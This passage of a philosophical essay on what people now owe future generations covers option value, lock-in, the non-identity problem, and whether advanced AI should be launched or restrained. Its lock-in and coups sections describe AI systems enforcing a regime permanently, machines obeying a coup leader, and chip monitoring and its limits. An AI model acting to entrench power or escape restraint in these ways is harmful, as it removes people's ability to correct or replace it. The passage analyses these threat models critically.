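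Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, applied a similar idea to climate policy in March 2021. A 2019 law required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, but included little detail about cuts after that. The constitution obliges the state to reach climate neutrality, so the more the law let people emit before 2030, the harsher the later restrictions would have to be, and these could affect nearly everything people do. The court called fundamental rights "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021). It held that one generation may not use up most of the carbon budget while making few of the cuts, if this would leave its successors with drastic losses of freedom. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the cuts after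 2030. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal website, describes the result as a right against the effects that the state's inaction now will have on people's freedom later.

The people who won the case were alive, and some were children. The full ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), explains that future generations "do not yet carry any fundamental rights". The state has a duty to protect them, but they have no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

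Parts of the reasoning apply well to AI. The court held that a state cannot excuse its own emissions by pointing to other countries', and a government could not easily excuse a reckless AI programme by pointing to China's or America's. It also held that lawmakers must take account of reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm while the science is still uncertain. But scientists can estimate a carbon budget and how much of it each tonne uses up, whereas nobody can calculate how much a new AI model reduces later people's freedom. The court also relied on an article of the German constitution about the natural environment, so its ruling is more a moral precedent for AI than a legal one.

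### What it is worth to wait and learn

Even people who cared only about themselves would have a reason to avoid irreversible steps, because they may soon know more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to choose later.

Suppose that launching an AI system is equally likely to produce a benefit worth 100 and a harm worth −100, and that nobody can undo it. Launching now is worth

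½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0.

Now suppose that a year of research would show which outcome to expect, and that the delay costs 10. The developers can launch if the news is good and drop the project if it is bad, so waiting is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 10 = 40.

The gain comes entirely from being able to refuse. If the developers would launch whatever the research found, waiting would be worth −10.

For waiting to be the better choice, the research also has to be reliable enough and the launch has to be hard to reverse. If the research gives the right answer 80% of the time, waiting is worth 20, but at 60% it is worth nothing. If people could switch off a bad system after losing only 5, launching at once would be worth 47.5 and would be better than waiting.

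These sums assume that nothing happens during the year. If a rival might launch a similar system before the research is finished, the developers may suffer the losses from delay and still lose the choice. The table shows what waiting is worth in that case. In the last column, the rival is less careful, and its system has only a 30% chance of turning out well.

| Chance that a rival launches first | Rival's system is equally safe | Rival's system is less safe |
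|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 25% | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 15 | −5 |
| 75% | 2.5 | −27.5 |

Waiting is better than launching now unless an equally safe rival is more than 80% likely to launch first. The threshold falls to about 44% if the rival is less careful. Two developers who each think the other reckless may therefore both launch immediately, although both would prefer that they both waited. An agreement to wait would solve this problem, but only if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

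The ability to make such an agreement is also an option, and it may not last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to. Barnett thinks four would be reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban, but one need not support a ban to accept the mechanisms he describes.

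His plan for restraint relies on the difficulty of hiding the 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips needed to train a leading model. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three to sixty each year on the estimates he cites. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, a threefold improvement every year would cut that to about 400 in five years and to a single chip in ten and a half. At sixtyfold, a single chip would be enough in under three years. These rates may not last that long, but inspectors cannot watch every computer in the world. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, because even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a cheap hard drive.

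The German case is a closer parallel here, because each year of AI progress makes later limits on it more intrusive, much as each tonne of carbon emitted makes later cuts more severe.

### How AI could fix the future in place

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that what we do now could bind later generations for a long time, despite some people's objection that empires and religions have always changed or collapsed. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, make mistakes and cannot choose their successors' values, and because rivals overthrow them. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes.

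In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill prefers this definition to one that counts something as locked in only if nobody can change it, because a dictator might be able to hold elections but never do so.

He summarises how, on their account, a dominant government could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

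1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts that system in charge of the country, or builds all police and military machines to obey the constitution and to consult the system in disputes.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check that they still follow the constitution.

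MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle American constitutional cases. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty.

Copying and storing software is already easy, but developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system a chosen goal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that making a behaviour persist through many generations of AI systems would presumably be harder still. The case for this kind of lock-in is argued carefully, but it depends on solving the problem of giving AI a chosen goal. If researchers learn to make AI do exactly what its owners intend, that would make superintelligence safe, but it would also make lock-in more realistic.

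The cures that 85-year-old Ada hopes for would add to this danger, since death has so far removed every tyrant. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his own mind, or trained an AI to imitate it, and staffed the government and army with the copies. Rulers might also design AI systems, and eventually children, to approve of them. They would then need no secret police. (Whether somebody born into such a world could complain of it is a harder question.)

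A regime does not need all these technologies at the start. If its leaders are secure for ten years, they can use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The argument holds only if each stage is very secure. With a 90% chance of surviving each stage, a regime would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. Still, ten stages would last more than 10,000 years, so even a regime that eventually failed could rule longer than civilisation has existed.

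Someone would first have to gain enough power to impose their choices on later generations. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group gain that power. A general planning a coup today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many plots fail because people refuse. Machines that obeyed only the general could replace the people who might refuse. William MacAskill thinks that if AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could also give one country a decisive advantage over the rest.

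There is plenty of historical evidence that people would try. MacAskill mentions the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He also mentions the purges of Stalin, Hitler and Pol Pot. But all three regimes fell, so history is better evidence of what rulers want than of whether AI would let them keep it, which remains a forecast.

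MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, narrowing the range of futures open to later generations. He expects most of the reduction to come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover. He bases the estimate on his own judgement rather than on data.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that did not. The winners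 could then spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, so voters would find the change harder to stop the longer it went on.

In the milder version of this future, people remain rich but decide less and less. Kulveit and his co-authors compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures have little influence over the states around them even though many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. Under the sufficiency standard, people could object to the harsher version but perhaps not to the milder one, while on Barry's view both are unjust.

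This is an argument from incentives, and its proponents have not measured how much influence people have lost. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes every feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow them down. People organise, strike and vote, and expecting AI to take over may provoke a major conflict. The American polls on slowing AI down fit this objection, but the objection shows only that the loss of influence is not inevitable. The opposition might lose, or might win through an emergency government that never gives up its powers.

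People may also come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot stop using it. In the model in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), each user's payoff from handing work to AI is

P(n)/C + r·n,

where n is the number of people who do so, P is the quality of the work, C is the effort it takes and r is the benefit of using the same tools as everyone else. Quality falls as n rises, because people get out of practice at checking and mistakes spread.

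An accountant working without AI might produce work with a quality of 90 for 9 units of effort, giving her a payoff of 10. With AI, the quality is the same but the effort is only 3, so her payoff rises to 30, even ignoring r. Once all accountants work this way and few can spot an error, quality falls to 60 and her payoff to 20. Everyone's accounts are now worse, but her payoff would still fall if she were the only one to stop using AI.

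The model shows how such a trap could form, but not how fast people lose their skills or whether they could relearn them. Dependence is also not unjust in itself, since nobody feels wronged by needing electricity. It becomes a problem if a society finds that its AI is dangerous and cannot switch it off without closing its hospitals. Barnett rates this kind of dependence as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that research could get stuck too, because AI makes existing scientific approaches more productive and so gives scientists more to lose by abandoning them for better ones, though this is also a conjecture.

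Some data exist on whether AI narrows what people think. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that chatbots learn opinions from their users and repeat them back, and that users mistake the echo for independent confirmation. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser talks to N − 1 people, who do not talk to each other. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. If

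(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to settle on a false belief, even though everybody keeps receiving accurate evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. For a chatbot with millions of users, tiny weights would be enough, although Qiu and his co-authors note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

They then had a language model play 100 people who consulted an AI authority on four controversial questions, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's opinions. On all four questions, the group ended up close to one extreme.

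Their real-world data come from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, looking mainly at ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. For individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

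Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than the theory. People who ask a chatbot about fewer topics may not have changed their minds, and something else may have changed at the same time as the chatbot versions. Their model also leaves out friends, newspapers and arguments at work, all of which can correct a false belief. The findings justify further study, but they don't show that the world's opinions are converging, let alone that later generations couldn't change them.

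### Which options to protect

Every choice closes some options. A city that builds a railway can no longer put a park on the same land, and a family that moves abroad changes which language its grandchildren will speak. If we owed later people every option we have, we could hardly do anything. Weiss allows for this with the word "unduly", and the German court weighs climate protection against other interests, giving climate protection more weight as climate change worsens. But under both approaches, somebody still has to decide which options matter most.

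It makes more sense to judge options by whether people need them in order to have others, and by how hard they would be to recover, than to count them. A hundred brands of cereal do not make up for losing the right to vote. Survival ranks highest on both tests, followed by health, education, the freedom to disagree and the power to replace a government. A society that keeps these can rebuild a railway or revive a style of music, but if it loses the power to replace its government, it may never recover anything its rulers dislike.

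No ranking can be completely neutral, so the objection that this one reflects a liberal way of life is partly right. A devout community, for example, might rather leave its descendants the true faith than the freedom to abandon it. The community can still teach its children the faith and hope that they keep it, but it must not make it impossible for them to leave. It would hardly want another community to do that to its descendants.

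The same principle counts against some ways of stopping AI. A permanent ban on superintelligence would take an enormous option away from everyone born later. Bostrom worries that enforcement systems could help a future dictator. His worry also applies to Barnett's plan, which would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Under the plan, inspectors might also interview researchers regularly about their work.

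Supporters of a ban can reply that it is easier to repeal a law than to recall a superintelligence. Scientists would still know how to build the chips, and people in 2080 could decide to go ahead. Governments could also make the ban lapse every few years unless a large majority renewed it, and could have inspectors monitor chips rather than private conversations. Barnett himself recommends that governments build the ability to restrain AI now, even if they never use it, and thinks this would cost relatively little. If governments wait until dangerous models exist, inspectors will have to monitor even small groups of chips and what people run on them, which is far more intrusive.

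These are good replies to the charge that a ban is as bad as any other lock-in, but a ban can still do harm. Ada would be dead before the repeal. The officials who enforce a ban may also come to depend on it for their jobs and power, and oppose letting it lapse. If they had highly capable AI systems to enforce it, they could make it permanent by the method that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. A ban meant to keep options open should therefore leave enforcement to people, whom later governments can dismiss.

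We can keep later generations' options open and still be right to make slavery very hard to bring back. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in the United States, except as punishment for crime, and repealing the amendment would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. This takes away an option that slaveholders once had, but a defender of open options can still approve, because slavery leaves the enslaved with almost no choices, while abolition takes from everyone else only the power to own them. Firm protection for voting and free speech is justified in the same way, since later people need both to correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

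But people also feel sure of values that turn out to be wrong. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless to anyone who fears that fascists will take over later, and that fascists could reason the same way about democrats. The framers of the American constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808 and barred any amendment on the subject before then. Later Americans could amend the constitution, though it took a civil war before they abolished slavery. They could not have done so if an AI system had enforced the original constitution exactly as the framers understood it and allowed no amendments.

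## Whether people who might never exist can be wronged

Suppose an AI system had enforced the framers' constitution from the beginning, and slavery still existed in America. A woman born into slavery in 1990 would have an obvious complaint against the people who owned her, but her complaint against the framers would be less clear. Without two more centuries of slavery, her ancestors would have lived in other places, met other people and had children at other times, so she would never have been born. If she is glad to be alive in spite of everything, it is hard to say how the framers made her worse off.

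Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as a conflict between beliefs that all seem obvious: that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone, that giving a person a flawed life still worth having does not make things worse for that person, and that some acts that create such lives are wrong.

### Parfit's Risky Policy

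The philosopher Derek Parfit made the problem famous. His 1983 paper *Energy Policy and the Further Future* compares two nuclear accidents. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of waste, and two centuries later leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Checking the tank would not have changed who was born, so the same people would have lived and escaped the accident if he had done his job. He has clearly harmed them.

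In the other case, a community chooses between two energy policies. It picks the Risky Policy, which will make people somewhat richer for two centuries but may cause a disaster after that. Radiation again kills and injures thousands, but this time the choice has also changed who exists. People with more money marry different partners and have children at different times, and a child conceived in a different month grows from a different egg and sperm. Parfit notes that a miners' strike in 1974 made British television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Such effects spread with every generation, and he asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

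After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. The disaster harms its victims, but their lives are still well worth living. The Risky Policy is therefore not worse for any of them, and the community can know this in advance. Parfit still thinks choosing the policy is wrong, and he is inclined to think the objection to it is just as strong as the objection to what the technician did.

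Parfit tests this idea on two medical programmes, only one of which a health service can afford. The first would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise leave their children with a disability. The second would find women with a temporary condition that has the same effect and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the second would only mean that different children were born. Parfit finds the programmes equally worthwhile, a position he later called the No Difference View. Many philosophers prefer a two-tier view, on which we have some reason to prevent harms that leave nobody worse off, but less reason than we have to prevent harms that make particular people worse off.

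The two views lead to the same conclusion about the Risky Policy, since thousands of deaths, even steeply discounted, outweigh a slightly higher income. They are more likely to lead to different conclusions about AI, because people like 85-year-old Ada could die waiting for a safer launch.

### Who could complain about advanced AI

A decision to launch superintelligence would change who is born much faster than an energy policy would. The news alone would alter how most people spent the next few days, so most children conceived after that would be different people from the ones their parents would otherwise have had. But the existence of anyone already alive or in the womb would not depend on the launch, so if it killed them, it would plainly be worse for them.

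The world has about 130 million births and 62 million deaths a year, so if AI killed everyone five years from now, more than nine in ten of the dead would be people who are alive today. If it happened in twenty years, about three-quarters would be. Nearly all the victims would be people who owed their existence to choices made now only if the catastrophe were a century or so away. For anyone who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe within years, the non-identity problem therefore matters much less than it does for nuclear waste.

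If humanity goes extinct, there are no later people to complain. If AI locks in a world where life is not worth living, its inhabitants have a clear complaint against whoever brought it about. The case is harder when the world is bad but life in it is still worth living. Suppose Leila is born in 2150 under a permanent dictatorship. She has enough to eat and a family she loves, but she can't vote, publish what she thinks or leave. She is glad to be alive, and she would never have existed if developers had waited for a safer launch in the 2020s.

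Leila's complaint against her rulers is straightforward. If the police arrest her for handing out a leaflet, they make her worse off than if they had left her alone, and the rulers could free her tomorrow without affecting whether she exists. It is harder to say whether the developers who risked creating this world also wronged her. If an AI system enforces the regime and nobody can switch it off, the developers may be the only people she could blame.

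### Rights and roles

James Woodward argued in the 1980s that we can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the flight crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. Similarly, developers might wrong Leila by knowingly risking a world in which she could not exercise her most basic rights, even if her life is good overall.

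The comparison is imperfect, because the airline could have respected the man's right by selling him a ticket. The developers could not have given Leila the vote, since she would not have existed in the free world they might have created. Parfit also thought that people in her position would waive their rights. If someone told him that his mother had wronged him by conceiving him with a condition that would shorten his life, he would not regret what she did. But being glad of a result is different from having permitted the act. The man who missed the flight may be delighted to be alive without thinking that the airline was entitled to turn him away.

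A stronger objection comes from Parfit's unfinished essay *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), published after his death. Parfit imagines two women, Sarah and Clare. Any child Sarah has will die at 40 from an inherited disease. If Clare conceives now, her child will have the same disease, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who lives to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare conceives now, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. If Sarah's child has no right to live past 40, neither does Clare's, so the objection to Clare conceiving now must involve the other child she could have had.

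Woodward's answer also covers only some bad futures. In Parfit's Depletion case, a community uses up its resources and leaves its successors with lives that are well worth living, but much worse than the lives other people could have had. If AI led to a free but permanently stagnant society, perhaps nobody in it could say that we had violated their rights. Appeals to rights work best against slavery and dictatorship, though these are the outcomes that people who worry about lock-in fear most.

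Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, instead draws on Scanlon's contractualism to argue that we owe duties to people as occupants of a "standpoint", a set of interests that anyone in certain circumstances typically has. Someone deciding where to bury nuclear waste can owe duties to the people who will live nearby without knowing who they will be, just as an electrician wiring a house can owe duties to its unknown future occupants. Kumar thinks we already judge risks in this way. Suppose a couple are told to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to protect their child from severe birth defects, and they ignore the advice. Even if the child is born healthy, we judge that they put their child at risk, without asking whether that particular child would have existed if they had taken the drug.

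On this account, Leila can object from the standpoint of someone living in 2150, since the developers could easily foresee that such a person would want to be free. This would fix a weakness in ex ante contractualism, which gives any particular possible child almost no complaint. Kumar measures the risk to whoever occupies that standpoint, however unlikely it was that Leila herself would exist.

Kumar can also explain the difference between Sarah and Clare by comparing their burdens. Clare would have to wait only two months to spare her child an early death, while Sarah would have to give up having children. By the same reasoning, the strength of Leila's case depends on how much people alive in the 2020s would have lost by waiting.

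Parfit's point about waiving rights has less force here. Kumar grants that people who owe their lives to a reckless policy cannot wholly regret it, but holds that they can still blame those who chose it for disregarding the interests of whoever would be alive at that time. A critic could accept this but argue that the developers may have shown contempt for future people in general without wronging Leila or anyone else in particular.

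Kumar thinks this matters a lot because people commonly believe that what we owe to each other takes priority over other moral reasons. If our duties about the future were not owed to anyone, governments could argue that protecting the jobs of living people comes before protecting their descendants from climate change. By the same argument, a cure for Ada would come before Leila's freedom.

### Comparing people who might exist

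Another answer is to compare how good each outcome would be for the people who live in it, even if they are different people. This is called a wide person-affecting view. On a narrow view, what matters is whether an act is worse for anyone in particular. Suppose waiting would have led to a free society in 2150 in which Leo was born instead of Leila. Leo's life would be better for him than Leila's is for her, and that counts against the early launch. A wide view also explains why Clare should wait and why Depletion is wrong.

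Parfit at first rejected wide principles because they seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. By 2017 he believed that one such principle avoids this result and gives the best solution to the non-identity problem.

The philosopher David Boonin agrees that the Risky Policy makes things go much worse, but denies that it is wrong, because it is worse for no one. He admits that this is hard to believe, since it implies that it is permissible to cause tens of thousands of deaths in order to live slightly better. To make it easier to accept, he compares the policy to not giving a small sum that would save a distant child's life. Most of us think that giving the money would be better, but not that keeping it is wrong.

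Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when the alternative would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. This principle seems right in Clare's case, because she loses almost nothing by waiting. It does not settle what AI developers should do, because waiting would be much worse for some people now alive. Boonin's view would excuse only dangers that fall entirely on people who owe their existence to the choice, such as a slow loss of human control that hurts nobody for a century. It would not excuse a launch that may kill people now alive, because that launch is worse for someone.

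Elliott Thornley argues that both narrow and wide views fail. His target is any view on which, other things being equal, we may create people who would have good lives but are not required to. Suppose we rate lives on a scale where 1 is barely worth living and 100 is wonderful, and you can choose between these options:

| Option | Amy's life | Bobby's life |
|---|---|---|
| Only Amy | 1 | Never exists |
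| Only Bobby | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If you can't have both children, narrow views let you choose either, since neither choice is worse for anyone who will exist. Now suppose you can also have both, each at welfare level 10. It is hard to believe that you may still have only Amy, at level 1, when having both would be better for her and would also give Bobby a good life. It is also hard to believe that you may have both, when Bobby alone could have a life at level 100. That leaves having only Bobby. But then adding an option you are not allowed to choose has made it wrong to have only Amy, which was permissible before.

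Wide views avoid this problem because they never allow you to have Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100. Thornley therefore supposes that you first choose whether to have Amy and, many years later, whether to have Bobby. Suppose you have Amy and then decline to have Bobby. If a wide view permits this, you may reach in two steps a result that it would be wrong to reach in one. If it forbids this, having Amy obliges you to have Bobby decades later, although a childless person would be free not to. The view may also forbid you to have Bobby, whose life would be wonderful, because you once turned down the chance to have a child with a life of 101.

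Defenders of wide views could reply that someone who knows that both choices are coming should be judged on their whole plan. A couple who have the child with the poor life, intending to refuse the other, have made a bad plan, even if neither step looks wrong alone. If they learn of the second chance only later, they have been unlucky. This reply is reasonable for families but awkward for societies, because one generation may make the first choice and another the second.

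Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. This would give us an extra reason to prevent extinction. But other things are seldom equal. Believing that future lives matter doesn't commit us to forcing anyone to have a child, just as believing that a kidney patient's life matters doesn't commit us to forcing anyone to donate a kidney. The argument also doesn't establish how many years of Ada's life a happy future person is worth. Philosophers can also reject the conclusion if they find a duty to create happy people harder to believe than any of these odd results, and quite a few do accept that someone may choose Amy over Bobby.

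### Extinction without later victims

Kumar's idea of standpoints helps in Leila's case, but it helps less with people who never exist. Kumar says that if nobody ends up living in the further future, choosing the Risky Policy was still wrong, but it wronged no one in that future. Kumar also excludes an interest in existing from the interests that make up a standpoint, so possible people cannot object to extinction on the grounds that it kept them from being born.

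Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, another contractualist, accepts this and looks for the wrong of extinction in its effects on living people. They can object to pain, an early death and the distress of knowing that nobody will come after them. She concludes that if a principle allowing extinction had no involuntary bad effects on current people, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction "would not be wrong" (quoted in Torres, 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*).

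Her account is severe enough for a company deciding whether to launch a dangerous system, because killing eight billion people against their will would be the greatest crime in history even if future lives counted for nothing. It is less satisfying on why human extinction would be especially bad. Torres, who defends a similar position, holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On that view, killing everyone is worse than killing 99% of people because about 80 million more people die. Parfit thought the difference between those two outcomes was greater than the difference between peace and the death of 99%, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for millions of years.

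Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference from extinction is that others will outlive them.

Parfit's 2017 essay opens with a case that separates the absence of future people from the deaths of existing ones. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. An AI that cured ageing might one day give people such a choice, and accepting it would be the better option under Bostrom's person-affecting models. Finneron-Burns would see no wrong in it if everybody really agreed and nobody minded being the last. Parfit believes that this outcome would very probably be much worse than a future with more people,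 given what our successors could achieve over a million or a billion years.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) offers a way to agree with Parfit without trying to maximise the number of happy lives. He argues that humanity is worth valuing for its own sake (it has "final value") and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. People who love a language want it to survive, but they do not think the world keeps getting better as more people speak it. Similarly, one can want humanity to continue without regretting the trillions of lives that Bostrom says we forgo with each second of delay.

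This view fits the choice about AI quite well. A ten-year delay would barely shorten humanity's existence, while a large reduction in the risk of extinction would do a great deal to protect it. But Frick's reason is not a complaint on anyone's behalf, so it is hard to weigh against Ada's complaint. We would not normally let patients die to save a language, and someone who thinks humanity deserves a greater sacrifice has to explain how much greater.

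It is also unclear what has to survive. *'Humanity'*, a paper on the meaning of the word, observes that most people use it for something more like a corporate body, independent of its members, than simply for all living humans. If we value humanity for its art, science, friendship and self-government, Leila's dictatorship could keep billions of people alive and still destroy much of what we value. Frick's reason would then count against some kinds of lock-in as well as extinction.

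### When almost every act harms someone

The facts behind the non-identity problem also create a problem for people who oppose the AI gamble because it might cause harm. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) estimate the harm that could follow from the drive to the shops mentioned earlier, which may change who is born by delaying other people for a few milliseconds. A person born as a result will probably have three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. That gives the new person roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal crash, and the expected number of fatal crashes grows as their children and grandchildren start to drive. The drive to the shops may eventually lead to hundreds or thousands of deaths.

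The drive will presumably prevent about as many deaths as it causes, so a utilitarian can treat the two as cancelling out, but someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it or failing to provide a benefit cannot. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to winning a dollar by rolling enchanted dice that are about equally likely to kill a stranger or save one. People who believe in a constraint against doing harm would refuse to roll, but then they should apparently also refuse to take the drive or do almost anything else.

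MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the victims of these distant accidents can include people who would have been born anyway, since a driver who exists because of your shopping trip can easily run over such a person. Victims who also owe their existence to the trip might seem to have no complaint, but MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before that describes everyone the trip affects.

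The argument makes a strict ban on causing harm useless for deciding about AI. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act that slightly changes 700,000 days in people's lives will probably change who is born. A new AI model that altered one day for 100 million people would pass that threshold more than a hundred times over, and so would a law that delayed the model. Both would lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened, so a strict ban would forbid both.

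James Lenman responds that we should ordinarily ignore effects that even a very conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed level of probability separates the foreseeable from the rest. If a chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore, it does not follow that we may ignore the same chance of killing a million. They are right about that, but the probability below which we may ignore an effect could fall as the stakes rise.

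Unruh replied that the drive raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen answer a similar objection with a case based on one of Frances Kamm's examples. A town can buy a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients inside. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Most people would still say that it would be wrong for the town to use it.

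This case also counts against Bostrom. Even if launching superintelligence increased every living person's life expectancy, developers would still be releasing a machine that might kill people, and good odds for everyone do not seem enough to justify that. The town knows exactly how the ambulance would kill, which is not true of the supermarket trip, and that may be why we condemn only the ambulance. But anyone who relies on this difference also has to explain what is wrong with rolling the dice, since nobody knows how the dice work.

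MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to aim every action at improving the very long-term future, for example by working to prevent extinction, so that the expected long-run benefits could outweigh the harms. But buying milk would then be permissible only if it helped future generations, and they admit that this seems extraordinarily demanding. Most people who believe in rights would give up less by narrowing the ban to serious, foreseeable dangers, as the case of having children already required. The narrower ban still gives developers a strong reason not to launch a system with a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

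### What each position keeps

These puzzles do not weaken the claims of people who are already alive. Ada can still object to a long wait, and 10-year-old Ben can still object to a dangerous launch he has not consented to. The non-identity problem does little to support the case for speed, because an early catastrophe would kill mainly the people whom speed is supposed to benefit.

Contractualists can keep Leila's complaint if they accept Kumar's standpoints, or something close to them. Weiss and Barry need a similar idea, since the people to whom we leave too few options would not have existed if we had left more. Maximin avoids this difficulty in Leila's case because it compares the worst position in each outcome, regardless of who occupies it. None of these views gives possible people a complaint about extinction. Someone who thinks extinction would be much worse than the deaths it involves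 has to rely on the value of future lives, as Parfit and Thornley do, or on the value of humanity itself.

Nadia, who is born in 2060 and owns no machines, would almost certainly never have existed if advanced AI had come later. Like Leila, she therefore has difficulty blaming people of the 2020s for the ownership rules that left her with nothing. But if a parliament refuses in 2085 to tax the owners of the machines, she does not owe her existence to that refusal, because she is already 25. The tax would make her better off.

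## Whether the living can be trusted to decide for the unborn

Nadia, a voter in 2085, can't vote in the 2020s, when other people decide how fast to build the machines that may leave her without work. Those people have a conflict of interest, because they will enjoy many of the benefits of advanced AI, while some of the harm may come only after they are dead.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has argued for 25 years that generations deciding for later ones tend to treat them unfairly and to hide this from themselves. His main example is climate change, which he compares in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) to the three storms that converged on the fishing boat *Andrea Gail*.

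In the global storm, emissions from any country change the climate everywhere, a vast number of people and institutions share the responsibility, and no world authority can make them stop. The intergenerational storm has the same three difficulties, spread over time. Gardiner quotes an estimate that 17% to 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years. No generation can cooperate with people who live that much later, and politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to think about them. The third storm is theoretical. Gardiner thinks even our best moral theories are poorly suited to questions about scientific uncertainty, nature, and people whose existence depends on what we do.

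### Countries can bargain, but generations cannot

Experts on international relations usually treat climate change as a prisoner's dilemma between countries. Suppose a country gains 10 by polluting, while its pollution costs it and its neighbour 7 each. If neither country pollutes, each gets 0. If both pollute, each gets 10 − 7 − 7 = −4. Yet each is better off by 3 if it pollutes, whatever the other does, so both pollute and end up worse off than if neither had.

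Countries can escape this trap. A treaty that fined polluters 4 would make stopping the better choice for each of them, and governments that trade with each other have ways to enforce the fine.

Suppose that each generation gains 10 by polluting, and every later generation loses 12 as a result. If they all pollute, the first ends up with 10, the second with −2, the third with −14 and the fourth with −26. Every generation except the first would prefer that nobody had polluted. But no generation can undo the damage it inherits, and each still gains 10 by polluting. The first generation is dead by the time the second could act, so the second can't fine it or pay it to stop.

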